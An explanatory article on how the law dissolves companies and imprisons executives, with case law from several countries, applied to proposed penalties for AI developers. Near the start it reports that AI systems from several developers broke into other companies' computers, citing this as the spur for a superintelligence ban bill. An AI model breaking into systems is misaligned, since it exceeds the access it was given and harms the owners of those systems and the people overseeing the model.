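# Dissolving companies and imprisoning executives: how the law's heaviest corporate penalties work, and how they would apply to AI developers

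## What a company is in law and what the two penalties are

Governments punish companies mostly with fines, but the law also allows two heavier penalties. A government can end a company's legal existence, which lawyers call dissolution and campaigners and journalists often call the corporate death penalty. It can also prosecute the people who ran the company and send them to prison. Governments usually seek the two penalties in different kinds of court case, and can impose either without the other. American courts seldom order dissolution as a punishment.

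Lawmakers proposed both penalties for developers of artificial intelligence (AI) in 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar cited those break-ins in September, when they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would subject companies that violate it to "the corporate death penalty" and people to as much as 20 years in prison, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office. It was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, Fortune reported in *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

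### The company as a legal person

The law treats a company as a person separate from its owners and workers, a status lawyers call legal personality. A company can own a building, borrow money, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. The classic English case is *Salomon v Salomon* (1897). Aron Salomon, a boot manufacturer, had turned his business into a company and held nearly all of its shares. After the company failed, the House of Lords ruled that he and the company were different persons and that he did not owe its debts.

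A corporation is the usual legal form for a large American business. Under section 101 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest American companies, anyone may form a corporation for any lawful business by filing a certificate of incorporation, or charter, with the state. The corporation exists once the state has the certificate on file, according to the commercial guide *Delaware General Corporation Law*. Partnerships and limited liability companies are also legal persons in most respects, but they file different papers and have no corporate charter.

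The legal basis for dissolution is the charter, through which a state recognises a corporation. If a corporation exists only because of that recognition, the state can attach conditions to it and withdraw it when the corporation breaks them. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Rhode Island Corporate Power Reset Act* (2026), a bill five state senators introduced that February, puts this view strongly, describing charter privileges as "conditional grants of legal status made by the State". Courts accepted the idea in the nineteenth century, and lawyers argue mainly about how serious the misconduct has to be to justify dissolution.

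Because a company is a separate legal person, its debts are its own. Under limited liability, shareholders can ordinarily lose only what they paid for their shares. If a court orders a company with $10 million in assets to pay $50 million to people it has injured, the company pays the $10 million and its shares become worthless. The victims cannot collect the other $40 million from the shareholders' savings. Limited liability covers only the company's debts, so it does not protect shareholders or managers from punishment, including prison, for frauds or crimes they personally commit.

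One company can also own another, as Alphabet owns Google. The owner is called the parent and the company it owns is the subsidiary. Each is a legal person with its own assets and debts, and the parent has the same protection as a human shareholder. The leading American case is *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), in which the federal government wanted a parent to pay for cleaning up a polluted chemical plant that its subsidiary had run. Some lower courts had held parents liable merely because they had authority to control how a subsidiary handled its waste. The Supreme Court returned to what it called the "bedrock principle" that a parent is not liable for its subsidiary's acts, as FindLaw recounts.

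The Court left two ways to hold the parent liable, which the law firm that argued the case for Bestfoods describes in Mondaq's *Environmental Law Bulletin*. A judge can disregard the separation between the two companies, or "pierce the corporate veil", typically where the owner has used the subsidiary as a sham or to commit fraud. Or the government can show that the parent itself operated the polluting plant and is therefore liable for its own conduct. Supervising the subsidiary as any owner would is not enough. *Bestfoods* concerned a pollution statute, but the principle behind it applies generally in company law. It limits what dissolution can achieve, because a state that dissolves a subsidiary leaves the parent in existence, with whatever money, staff and technology the parent holds.

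### Criminal, civil and regulatory cases

The same conduct by a company can lead to three kinds of proceeding, which differ in who starts them, how much that party has to prove and what the outcome can be. The table gives the usual American position.

| | Criminal case | Civil lawsuit | Regulatory proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings it | A prosecutor, on behalf of the government | An injured person or company, or a government acting as plaintiff | The agency that enforces the rule |
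| Standard of proof | Beyond reasonable doubt | Usually, more likely than not | Usually, more likely than not |
| State of mind | Usually a guilty one | Often carelessness; sometimes none | Often none |
| Typical results | Fine, forfeiture, payments to victims, probation; prison for human defendants | Damages; a court order to do or stop something | Civil penalty, loss of a licence, a ban on holding company office |

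Forfeiture means handing over money or property connected with the crime. Probation, for a company, is a period of court supervision with conditions attached.

Dissolution can fall under more than one branch of law, but in the United States it is mostly a civil remedy. A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, asks a court to end the company, and in many cases needs no criminal conviction first. Only a criminal case can lead to prison as a punishment. A government that wants both penalties may therefore have to win two cases under different standards of proof, and the evidence that persuades a judge to dissolve the company may not be enough to convict the chief executive.

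The biggest obstacle to convicting an executive is often the state-of-mind requirement, which lawyers call mens rea. Most serious crimes require both a forbidden act and a particular mental state, and American law commonly ranks these states by blameworthiness. For example, a manager might release a software agent that wipes a hospital's records. The manager acted with intent if they wanted the records wiped, and with knowledge if they had another aim but were practically certain the agent would wipe them. They were reckless if they were aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and released the agent anyway. They were criminally negligent if they never noticed the risk and that failure was a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take. Ordinary carelessness normally leads to damages rather than a conviction.

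The mental state that a law specifies can determine whether an act is a crime at all, or how long the sentence is. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules faces up to 10 years in prison, and one who does so wilfully, which the law treats as worse, faces up to 20. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the Sanders–Casar bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The bill's supporters may see that breadth as a merit, because few developers intend to build a system they cannot control, and a law limited to intentional violations would apply to almost none of them.

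A company has no mind, so courts need a rule, known as attribution, to decide whose acts and thoughts count as the company's. It also has no body, so no court can jail it. Judges can take its money, put it under supervision or, where a statute allows, end its existence, because those sanctions apply to property and legal status, which a company has. Imprisonment requires a human defendant, who must be charged and convicted separately, so a company's guilty plea does not convict any of its employees. In some legal systems, the idea of a criminal company is itself in doubt. German law does not recognise corporate crime, and German authorities fine companies for administrative violations instead, while courts in France and the United States can convict companies.

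### Four meanings of "corporate death penalty"

In its strict sense, the phrase means court-ordered dissolution. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, explains the wording of the Sanders–Casar proposal as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently stops its business. The standard historical example is the North River Sugar Refining Corporation, which New York's highest court ordered dissolved in 1890. The judges reasoned that a corporation may do only what its charter permits, and that the state may end one that goes further and harms the public. Winding up follows dissolution. Someone collects the company's assets, pays its creditors and gives the owners anything left over. Dissolution alone therefore doesn't confiscate the company's assets, and the shareholders of a rich company with few debts could receive a good deal of money.

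People also use the phrase when a company loses a licence or is excluded from government contracts or programmes, which is called debarment. An accounting firm cannot audit public companies without a licence, and a defence manufacturer may have no important customer other than the government. Either measure can end a company's business, but the company still exists as a legal person and can try another trade.

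A company can also collapse after a criminal case without a judge ordering its dissolution. The usual example is Arthur Andersen, once one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. A jury convicted it of obstructing an official proceeding after it destroyed documents about its client Enron, an energy company that had fraudulently hidden its losses. Andersen gave up its licences in 2002 and stopped auditing. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, too late to save the firm. Salon's opinion article *Bring back the corporate death penalty* cites Andersen as a fairly recent example of the government destroying a business as punishment, although it defines the penalty as judicial dissolution, which Andersen never underwent. The article also proposes breaking up Amazon, a competition-law remedy that would leave several companies in place of one.

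The last meaning is an order to destroy a product. For an AI developer, this would be the model, the trained system that its services run on. US regulators have already required some companies to delete models built on unlawfully obtained data, a measure known as model deletion. A developer can survive such an order if it has other models or the money to train a new one. A model can also outlast its developer, because it is a set of computer files that a buyer in the winding up could keep using. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, lists the two measures separately. A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system, and dissolution would be the penalty for the company.

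The end of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, shows how these meanings differ. Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019, facing thousands of lawsuits. In November 2020 it pleaded guilty to three federal conspiracy charges covering fraud on the United States, drug-law violations and illegal payments to induce prescriptions. It kept trading for more than five years after the plea. In April 2026 a federal judge, Madeline Cox Arleo, sentenced it to a fine of $3.544 billion and a forfeiture of $2 billion, according to the Department of Justice's announcement, *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*.

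Neither the fine nor the forfeiture required Purdue to dissolve. Prosecutors instead agreed to credit up to $1.775 billion against the forfeiture if Purdue ceased to operate in its current form and a company with a public purpose took its place. *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (Mulvihill, 2026) reports that the federal government agreed to collect only the remaining $225 million. The company ended through the bankruptcy settlement. Purdue was a limited partnership, so it had no corporate charter for a state to revoke.

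Purdue announced in one statement that it had ceased operations and was re-emerging as a nonprofit, according to NTD's *Purdue Pharma Dissolves in Bankruptcy, Names Board of Nonprofit Successor*. The successor, Knoa Pharma, began work on 1 May 2026 and still sells OxyContin, but under much stricter terms. PharmaVoice reports that a nonprofit foundation owns all of Knoa, that Knoa may not promote opioids or lobby, and that an independent monitor watches its sales. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, called Purdue "shut down forever". That is accurate about the legal person and the Sackler family's ownership of it, but OxyContin is still licensed for sale.

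Nobody went to prison in the case, because prosecutors had charged only the company. The Sacklers agreed to pay up to $7 billion over 15 years. They had received about $10.7 billion from Purdue between 2008 and 2018, and said that nearly half of it went on taxes. Judge Arleo heard about five hours of statements from bereaved families and former patients, many of whom asked her to reject the deal. She approved it, and told them she was aware that "those who started the epidemic will not serve a sentence", Mulvihill reported.

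## How a company is convicted of a crime

A prosecutor who charges a company usually has to prove that a particular person committed the crime, and that the crime counts as the company's under the country's attribution rule. American federal courts attribute the crimes of almost any employee to the company. For decades, English courts attributed only the crimes of people at the very top, until Parliament widened the rule in stages between 2010 and 2026. Australian law and a British statute on deaths caused by companies allow a jury to judge how the company itself was run. Germany does not convict companies.

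### The American rule

US federal courts use respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), a rule they borrowed from the law of civil damages. A company is guilty if an employee or agent committed the crime within the scope of the job and meant at least partly to benefit the company. The employee's rank makes no difference, and the company need not have profited.

The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). A jury had convicted the railroad and its assistant traffic manager, Fred L. Pomeroy, of paying rebates to the American Sugar Refining Company and others on sugar shipped from New York to Detroit. The trial judge fined the railroad $108,000 and Pomeroy $6,000. The Elkins Act, which banned such rebates, treated what employees did within the scope of their jobs as the railroad's own acts. The railroad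 argued that this was unconstitutional, but the Court upheld the Act. Companies already had to pay damages for what their agents did on the job, even when the agents disobeyed express orders, and the Court saw no reason why Congress could not extend that principle to crime. Lower courts later applied the rule to federal crimes even where the statute does not specify whose acts count as the company's.

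A 1972 case against Hilton Hotels shows how broadly the rule applies. Hotels and suppliers in Portland, Oregon, had agreed to fund an association that attracted conventions to the city, and the hotels favoured suppliers that paid. Hilton's local managers twice told their purchasing agent not to take part. He threatened a supplier with the loss of Hilton's business anyway, and testified that he did so out of personal annoyance. A federal appeals court upheld Hilton's conviction. Good rules and clear instructions are therefore no defence, although prosecutors consider them when deciding whether to charge, and judges when setting the fine.

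The requirement of benefit excludes some cases. In 1962 an appeals court reversed convictions of Standard Oil of Texas because the employees responsible had been working for an outsider's benefit, not their employer's. Many American states use a narrower rule for serious crimes, which requires that the board or a senior manager authorised or recklessly tolerated the crime. This rule comes from the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962.

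### Knowledge spread across several employees

Respondeat superior fails when no single employee has the whole guilty state of mind. For example, one clerk may know the facts while another knows the legal duty. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew, an approach known as collective knowledge.

Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer of one bank handed a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in cash. The bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide up tasks and information, and that a bank should not escape a reporting duty because of how it divided them. The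 bank was fined $1.24 million.

Combining employees' knowledge is easier to justify than combining their intentions. If one employee misstates a figure in good faith and another, who never sees the statement, knows the correct figure, the company knows the truth but nobody has lied. A federal appeals court in Washington relied on this distinction in 2010, in a civil fraud case against the contractor Science Applications International Corporation. It set aside a verdict because the jury might have combined several employees' innocent knowledge into a guilty state of mind. Collective knowledge is therefore most useful for prosecuting failures to report or act, and least useful for prosecuting fraud.

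### From the directing mind to the senior manager

English courts began from a much narrower rule. For a crime with a mental element, they asked whether the offender was the company's "directing mind and will", someone so senior that the person's thoughts counted as the company's own. In the leading case, *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop ran out of washing powder at an advertised low price, an assistant put out full-price packets, and the manager failed to notice. Tesco had a defence if the offence was the fault of "another person" and the company had taken proper care. The House of Lords acquitted Tesco, holding that the manager was "another person" because he ran one shop among hundreds and carried out the board's instructions without exercising its powers.

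The test became stricter still in 2018, when the Serious Fraud Office tried to revive charges against Barclays over money it had raised from Qatari investors during the 2008 financial crisis. The High Court refused because, although the accused included a former chief executive, the board had kept the final decision on the fundraising. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Corporate Prosecutions*, summarises the ruling as requiring a directing mind to have full discretion to act independently of the board in the function concerned. The owner of a ten-person firm meets that test easily, but a bank with committees and layers of delegation may have nobody who does, so large companies were the hardest to convict.

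The *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* replaced the test for convicting companies of fraud, bribery, money laundering and other listed economic crimes. From 26 December 2023, a company was guilty if a senior manager committed one of these crimes while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is anyone, whatever their job title, who plays a significant role in deciding how the whole or a substantial part of the business is run, or in running it. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) suggests senior managers could include regional managers, heads of divisions and senior finance staff.

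Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended the same test to every criminal offence in the United Kingdom. Baker McKenzie's *The new senior manager test* (2026) reports that the section took effect on 29 June 2026. The directing-mind test still matters mainly for conduct before that date. The section also covers foreign companies, except for some conduct that takes place wholly abroad.

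Section 250 is harsher than the American rule in one respect, because the manager need not have meant to benefit the company. Slaughter and May points out that a finance director who diverts the company's money to a private account could make the company guilty of a fraud of which it was the victim, although prosecutors might well decide that such a case was not in the public interest. *Section 250* (Hargreaves, 2026) stresses that good compliance is no defence. It is uncertain how much will change in practice. Slaughter and May found that prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version by 22 May 2026, so no court had settled who counts as a senior manager.

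A company can be guilty only of an offence that carries a fine, which rules out murder. Prosecutors also cannot charge a dissolved company unless a court first cancels the dissolution or restores the company to the register. The Crown Prosecution Service tells its lawyers to watch for companies that may go into liquidation to avoid enforcement. A government that wants to convict and dissolve a British company should therefore secure the conviction first.

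### Failure to prevent

A company can be convicted of a failure-to-prevent offence even if no sufficiently senior person committed a crime. It is guilty if someone working for it committed the underlying crime while it lacked proper safeguards. Parliament created the first of these offences for bribery in 2010, then added offences for tax evasion in 2017 and for fraud in section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. The fraud offence came into force on 1 September 2025.

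Under section 199 the prosecution must prove, beyond reasonable doubt, that:

- the organisation was large, meaning that in the previous financial year it met at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million and more than 250 employees;
- an employee, agent, subsidiary or other person providing services for it committed one of the listed fraud offences;
- that person intended to benefit the organisation, directly or indirectly, or a client they were serving on its behalf.

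According to the Home Office's *Offence of failure to prevent fraud introduced by ECCTA*, the prosecution does not have to show that managers ordered the fraud or knew of it. The company has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable prevention procedures, or that it was reasonable to have none. It has to prove this only to the civil standard (more likely than not), but it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

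Criminal law does not usually place that burden on the defendant, who can normally stay silent and make the prosecution prove everything. The justification is that the company wrote its own procedures and holds the records of whether anyone followed them. The Crown Prosecution Service notes that a lack of records may itself count as evidence. Critics can fairly answer that nobody knows in advance what a jury will consider reasonable. Government guidance sets out six principles, but following them does not guarantee an acquittal.

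The only punishment under section 199 is a fine, which has no upper limit in the Crown Court. A conviction may also do less damage than one for fraud itself, which the law firm Slaughter and May expects to carry a greater risk of debarment from public contracts. The bigger weakness is that section 199 applies only to listed frauds, so it does not cover a company whose employee recklessly releases a dangerous product without deceiving anyone for gain.

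### Judging how the company was run

Australia's federal Criminal Code, enacted in 1995, allows prosecutors to prove a company's guilty state of mind from its "corporate culture", meaning an attitude, policy, rule or practice in the company or in the part of it where the offence happened. An employee must still have committed the forbidden act as part of their job. The company has the required intention, knowledge or recklessness if its culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach, or if it failed to maintain a culture that required staff to obey the law. For example, a written ban on falsifying records would not protect a company whose staff knew that managers rewarded falsification.

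The rule comes closer than the others to describing how misconduct happens in large organisations, but it is hard to use. Prosecutors have to prove an informal practice beyond reasonable doubt, often with evidence from employees who took part in it. They have rarely used the rule, partly because Parliament excluded it from much of Australian company and financial law.

The United Kingdom took a similar approach to deaths after a manslaughter prosecution failed under the directing-mind test. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Its operator was prosecuted, but the case collapsed in 1990 because no sufficiently senior person was individually guilty. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, in force since April 2008, removed the need to prove that such a person was guilty. An organisation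 is guilty if the way it managed or organised its activities caused a death and was a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. A breach is gross if the organisation's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected. The jury may consider attitudes and accepted practices that encouraged the failure.

Parliament also required that senior management's part in the failure be a substantial element of the breach. This brings back some of the old difficulty, because a large company's senior managers are often far from the site of the accident. Courts convicted at least 27 companies between February 2011 and January 2022 and, consistent with that difficulty, most were small or medium-sized businesses in work such as building, roofing and waste disposal. The deaths typically involved falls, collapsing structures or machinery. The first company convicted, Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings,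 paid £385,000 after a trial pit collapsed on a young geologist. The largest fine was £1.2 million and the smallest £8,000. When prosecutors charged a much bigger organisation, an NHS hospital trust in Kent, the judge stopped the trial in 2016 for lack of evidence.

Section 250 may change this. The 2007 Act abolished gross negligence manslaughter for companies, but a senior manager can still commit it, and section 250 makes a company guilty of any offence its senior manager commits. The courts have not yet decided whether section 250 overrides the abolition.

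### Germany's administrative fines

German criminal law rests on personal guilt, and the traditional view is that an organisation cannot have any. Under the Act on Regulatory Offences, the authorities can instead fine a company when a person in a leading position commits a crime or regulatory offence that breaches the company's duties or enriches it. Failing to supervise staff properly is itself a regulatory offence, so a junior employee's crime can lead to a fine if proper supervision would have prevented it or made it much harder. Prosecutors must normally pursue people they suspect of crimes, but they can choose whether to seek a fine against a company.

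Volkswagen's diesel fraud led to a criminal conviction in the United States but only an administrative fine in Germany. Its engineers had written software that reduced a car's emissions during official tests. In the United States, the company pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017 and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. In Germany, prosecutors in Braunschweig fined it €1 billion in 2018 for failures of supervision. Of that, €5 million was punishment, the legal maximum for a negligent breach, and the other €995 million took away its gains.

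### One false report under each rule

An example shows the differences. A large software company must send a regulator a safety report before it can sell a program that controls hospital drug pumps. An engineer has not finished the tests. Her manager, who does not know this, insists on Friday's deadline, and she writes that the program passed. In a second version, the head of the medical division, which brings in a third of the company's revenue, knows the tests are unfinished and tells her to write that the program passed.

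| Rule | The engineer acts alone | The division head orders it |
|---|---|---|
| US respondeat superior | Guilty | Guilty |
| US collective knowledge | Not needed, because the engineer knew everything | Not needed |
| English directing mind (older conduct) | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |
| UK senior manager | Not guilty | Guilty |
| UK failure to prevent fraud | Guilty if the lie was a fraud and the company cannot prove reasonable procedures | Same |
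| Australian corporate culture | Guilty only if the culture encouraged or allowed it | Guilty, unless the company proves it took due care to prevent it |
| UK corporate manslaughter | Not guilty, because nobody died | Not guilty, for the same reason |
| German administrative fine | Fine if supervision was poor; no conviction | Fine; no conviction |

The American result follows from the engineer's wish to get the product approved on time, which would benefit her employer. Her fear of her manager and the company policy against what she did make no difference. Collective knowledge would matter if she had believed a colleague who told her the tests had passed. The company would then have known the truth through the colleagues who saw the results, but a court following the 2010 decision would probably refuse to convict it of lying unless one of them meant to deceive the regulator.

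In Britain, the manager's seniority matters less than whether the manager committed an offence. Setting a hard deadline is not a crime, so a manager who insists on Friday does not make the company guilty, however senior the manager is. The division head who asks for the lie is a party to it, and because she runs a substantial part of the business, section 250 makes the company guilty too. Under the directing-mind test, the company could still argue that the board had never given her full control of dealings with the regulator.

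English law treats a false statement as fraud if the speaker is dishonest and intends a financial gain, for themselves or someone else, or a financial loss to another. An engineer who lies so that the company can start selling on Monday meets that test. If she lies only to avoid an argument, she may not have committed fraud. In that case section 199 does not apply, although she may have broken a specific safety law. Some safety laws require no guilty state of mind, and for those offences English courts can hold a company responsible for an ordinary employee's act, much as American courts do.

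If a pump later gave a patient a fatal dose because of the fault that the tests would have found, the company could be convicted of corporate manslaughter. The false report alone would not be enough, and prosecutors would need to show that senior managers had, for instance, set schedules that left no time for testing and assigned nobody to check the results. All these outcomes assume that a human wrote the false report. A report written by an AI agent raises separate problems of attribution.

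### Does it make sense to punish a company?

The railroad in *New York Central* told the Supreme Court that fining the company really punished its shareholders, who had done nothing wrong and had no chance to defend themselves. Critics of corporate criminal liability still make this argument. They say a company has no mind that could choose to do wrong and feels nothing when punished, so the punishment falls on people. Shareholders lose money, including some who may have bought their shares years after the crime. If the penalty is heavy, employees who never heard of the false report can lose their jobs, while the person who wrote it may have moved to a competitor.

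The usual reply is that the company receives the gains from the crime and controls the precautions against it. The US Supreme Court noted that New York Central paid the rebates from its own funds, and the rebates kept valuable sugar traffic on its lines. If a court punished only the assistant traffic manager, the railroad would keep the traffic and could hire another manager. The software company would likewise keep the revenue from an early launch, and it alone decides how long testing lasts, who checks the results and whether bonuses depend on deadlines. Shareholders receive profits they did nothing to earn, so making them share the losses is not obviously unfair.

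This reply is a strong argument for making companies pay, but not for convicting them. Civil damages and regulatory penalties can also remove gains and reward precautions, and they usually require less proof. Germany took nearly a billion euros in gains from Volkswagen without a conviction. Supporters of corporate criminal liability therefore have to add that a conviction expresses public condemnation, which is a good answer only if it makes sense to condemn a company.

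The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company can itself be blamed, because organisations reach decisions that are not simply those of their members. Suppose three directors agree that a product should go on sale only if its tests were sound and its results were good. The first accepts both points, the second only that the tests were sound, and the third only that the results were good. If the board votes on each point separately, both pass by two to one and the product goes on sale, although two of the three directors think the conditions are not met. The decision comes from the board's procedure, so blaming the directors one by one would miss part of what went wrong. A sceptic can accept this and still argue that the remedy is to change the procedure, because a company cannot feel blame.

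The argument that punishment makes companies take precautions supports fines better than it supports dissolution, because a fined company still has a business to protect and a reason to test its next product properly. The case for dissolution has to rest on stopping a business that is too dangerous to continue, or on warning other companies.

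## How a US state dissolves a company

To shut down a corporation permanently, a state's attorney general normally has to file a civil suit asking a judge to dissolve it and supervise its winding up. The suit does not require a criminal conviction, and dissolution as part of a criminal sentence follows separate rules. In modern cases, judges have mainly dissolved shell companies and businesses that had already closed. They have been much more reluctant to dissolve organisations that are still serving customers or members.

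### Bringing the case

Under section 284 of the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*, these cases go to the Court of Chancery, where judges hear business disputes without a jury. Only the attorney general can bring them, and the court once rejected a complaint because the attorney general had not signed it.

To dissolve a company, New York's attorney general sues in the state's supreme court, which despite its name is a trial court. Either side can insist on a jury under section 1101 of the New York Business Corporation Law. In California, section 1801 of the Corporations Code lets the attorney general act on a private person's complaint, but the complainant cannot force a suit. In 1998 a coalition of campaigners asked California's attorney general, Dan Lungren, to dissolve the oil company Unocal over its environmental record and its pipeline partnership with Burma's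 military government, and he refused within days.

| | Delaware, section 284 | New York, section 1101 | California, section 1801 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | "Abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers, privileges or franchises | Fraud in forming the corporation; exceeding its legal authority; doing business in a "persistently fraudulent or illegal manner"; abusing its powers contrary to public policy | Having "seriously offended" against the statutes regulating corporations; fraudulent abuse of corporate powers; breaking a law that carries forfeiture; five years of unpaid state tax |
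| Chance to correct the fault first | None, though a new corporation has two years to start using its powers | None | 30 days' notice, if the corporation can correct the fault itself |
| Orders available | Revocation, plus just and equitable orders about assets, shareholders and creditors | Dissolution, at the court's discretion | Dissolution, or "other or partial relief" |

Franchises here are the rights a state grants to a corporation. The wording of each state's statute affects which misconduct counts as grounds for dissolution. A California manufacturer that breaks a product-safety law has not clearly violated a statute "regulating corporations", so the attorney general might have to prove a fraudulent abuse of corporate powers instead. Delaware's statute is broad enough to cover the same manufacturer, but it leaves the judge to decide how much lawbreaking amounts to abuse.

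These suits are different from the routine cancellations that follow unpaid taxes. Records of the Delaware General Assembly show that Walter Bacon, the state's governor for most of the 1940s, repealed the charters of a long list of corporations in one proclamation because they had paid no tax for two years. The state did not have to prove that any of them, including the Ace Club and the Acme Specialty Company, had harmed the public.

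### How serious and sustained the abuse must be

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Young v. National Ass'n for Advance. of White People* (1954) describes what judges usually look for. The association was a segregationist group whose president, Bryant Bowles, held meetings in Delaware after Milford High School admitted eleven Black students. About two-thirds of the school's students then stayed away. The attorney general sued to revoke the association's charter and asked the court to halt the group's activities until trial.

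The judge wrote that courts generally require "a sustained course of fraud, immorality or violations of statutory law". He found that the group had exceeded its charter and had tried to make parents break the school-attendance law. But the boycott no longer threatened attendance, and he was wary of judging a corporation on its political speech. He also thought a complete freeze would deprive the group of its corporate rights as fully as a "death sentence" would. He refused the freeze and left the decision on the charter for a later hearing.

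Repeated crime can be enough for a state to dissolve a company. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Craven v. Fifth Ward Republican Club* (1958) concerned a Wilmington club chartered for charity and political education. The attorney general said it existed mainly to sell alcohol at illegal hours. The state's Liquor Commission had found the club's president guilty of illegal sales four times in seven years, and he refused to answer questions about recent months because he might incriminate himself. The club argued that the attorney general should have gone to a criminal court. The judge disagreed, writing that "continued serious criminal violations" by a corporation's agents in the course of their work could well be a misuse of its charter. For the time being, he banned only the illegal sales.

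Delaware revoked the charter of the Decimo Club in a 1928 case that *Young* cites. The club had registered as a nonprofit, but its more than 60,000 members had to pay $5 a month into a linked investment trust. The judge concluded that making profits was one of the club's main purposes and that it had registered as a nonprofit to get around the state's corporation and tax laws.

H2O's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024), part of an online law textbook, describes similar distinctions in other states. An Illinois medical college lost its charter in 1899 for giving degrees to anyone who paid $25, although the court did not find that the college had committed a crime. In 1912 Tennessee's highest court let a Nashville baseball club keep its charter because its offence, repeatedly breaking the Sabbath law by playing on Sundays, was too minor.

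These tests suit a business whose everyday activity is itself the wrongdoing, such as a college that sells degrees. A single disaster, even one that kills many people, is neither sustained nor persistent, so the attorney general would probably need to prove that the company had ignored the law for some time beforehand.

People disagree about whether a civil court should have this power. The *Model Corporate Charter Revocation Act*, from the campaign group Free Speech For People, treats charters as conditional privileges, as the Rhode Island bill does. On that view, withdrawing a charter is closer to cancelling a licence than to punishing a crime. The objection is that the consequences can be worse than those of most criminal convictions, even though the standard of proof is lower and, in Delaware, there is no jury. Judges have partly met this objection by requiring, as in *Young*, that the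 abuse be clear.

### What the judge can order instead

A judge can decline to dissolve a company even after proof of abuse. New York judges have this discretion under the Business Corporation Law's *Judgment or final order of dissolution*, and in a suit by the attorney general they must treat the public interest as "of paramount importance". That can favour the company if, for example, a fraudulent firm runs the only hospital in a county, because closing it could harm the public more than keeping it open under supervision.

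The milder choices include a ban on the illegal activity, as in *Craven*, and an order to put matters right, which *Maryland Corporations and Associations Section 3-513* lists among a judge's options. New York judges can also appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes control of a company's property, at any stage of the case. The New York Business Corporation Law's *Preservation of assets; appointment of receiver* (2014) allows the court to keep the business running while the case continues. Such an order protects customers and staff and stops managers from moving money out of the company before judgment.

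### Winding up: who gets paid

A company dissolved in Delaware continues to exist for at least three years so that it can sell its property, pay its debts and finish its lawsuits, but it may not carry on its old business. People it injured can still sue it, and prosecutors can still charge it. In Britain, prosecutors must have a dissolved company restored before they can charge it.

After revoking a charter, the Court of Chancery can appoint trustees or receivers to wind up the company's affairs. Whoever does this may notify creditors and give them at least 60 days to submit claims. A company that uses this procedure must also ask the court how much to set aside for claims that nobody has made yet but that are likely to emerge within five years. The court can extend that period to ten years. This reserve matters when a product's harm emerges slowly, as with a drug whose side effects appear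 years later.

After dissolution, a New York company may not do any new business but may sell its assets "for cash at public or private sale", according to the New York Business Corporation Law's *Procedure after dissolution* (2014). When a receiver distributes the money, lenders with a valid prior claim on particular property are paid first. The New York Business Corporation Law's *Order of payment by receiver* puts workers' wages next, followed by debts to the federal government, money the company held in trust and certain court judgments secured on land. The remaining creditors share what is left in proportion to what the company owes them.

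Suppose a dissolved company has $100 million. It owes a bank $30 million secured on its factory, its workers $5 million, the federal government $20 million, and suppliers and injured customers $90 million. The first three receive everything they are owed, which leaves $45 million, so the suppliers and customers get 50 cents on the dollar and the shareholders get nothing. If the company had $400 million instead, it would pay all $145 million of its debts and the shareholders would divide $255 million, less the costs of the process. (A company that cannot pay its debts may end up in federal bankruptcy court, which uses a different order of payment.)

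In Delaware, a dissolved company that has notified its creditors cannot pay shareholders until at least 150 days after the last notice rejecting a claim. If a valid claim appears later, shareholders may have to return up to the amount they received. New York is harsher on the owners of companies whose shares are not publicly traded. The ten largest shareholders are personally liable for certain unpaid wages under the New York Business Corporation Law's *Liability of shareholders for wages due to laborers, servants or employees* (2018).

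Employees can claim unpaid wages but have no right to keep their jobs, though some may keep working if a buyer takes over a factory or a whole division. These statutes do not prevent the buyer from running much the same business as before, so a judge who wants the activity to stop has to restrict the sale or ban the activity separately.

### Quo warranto and the trusts

Modern dissolution suits descend from quo warranto, an action that English kings used from the Middle Ages to make people prove their right to local powers and privileges. It was open to political abuse, as in 1683, when Charles II used it to take away the City of London's charter. Parliament restored the charter after his brother, James II, lost the throne.

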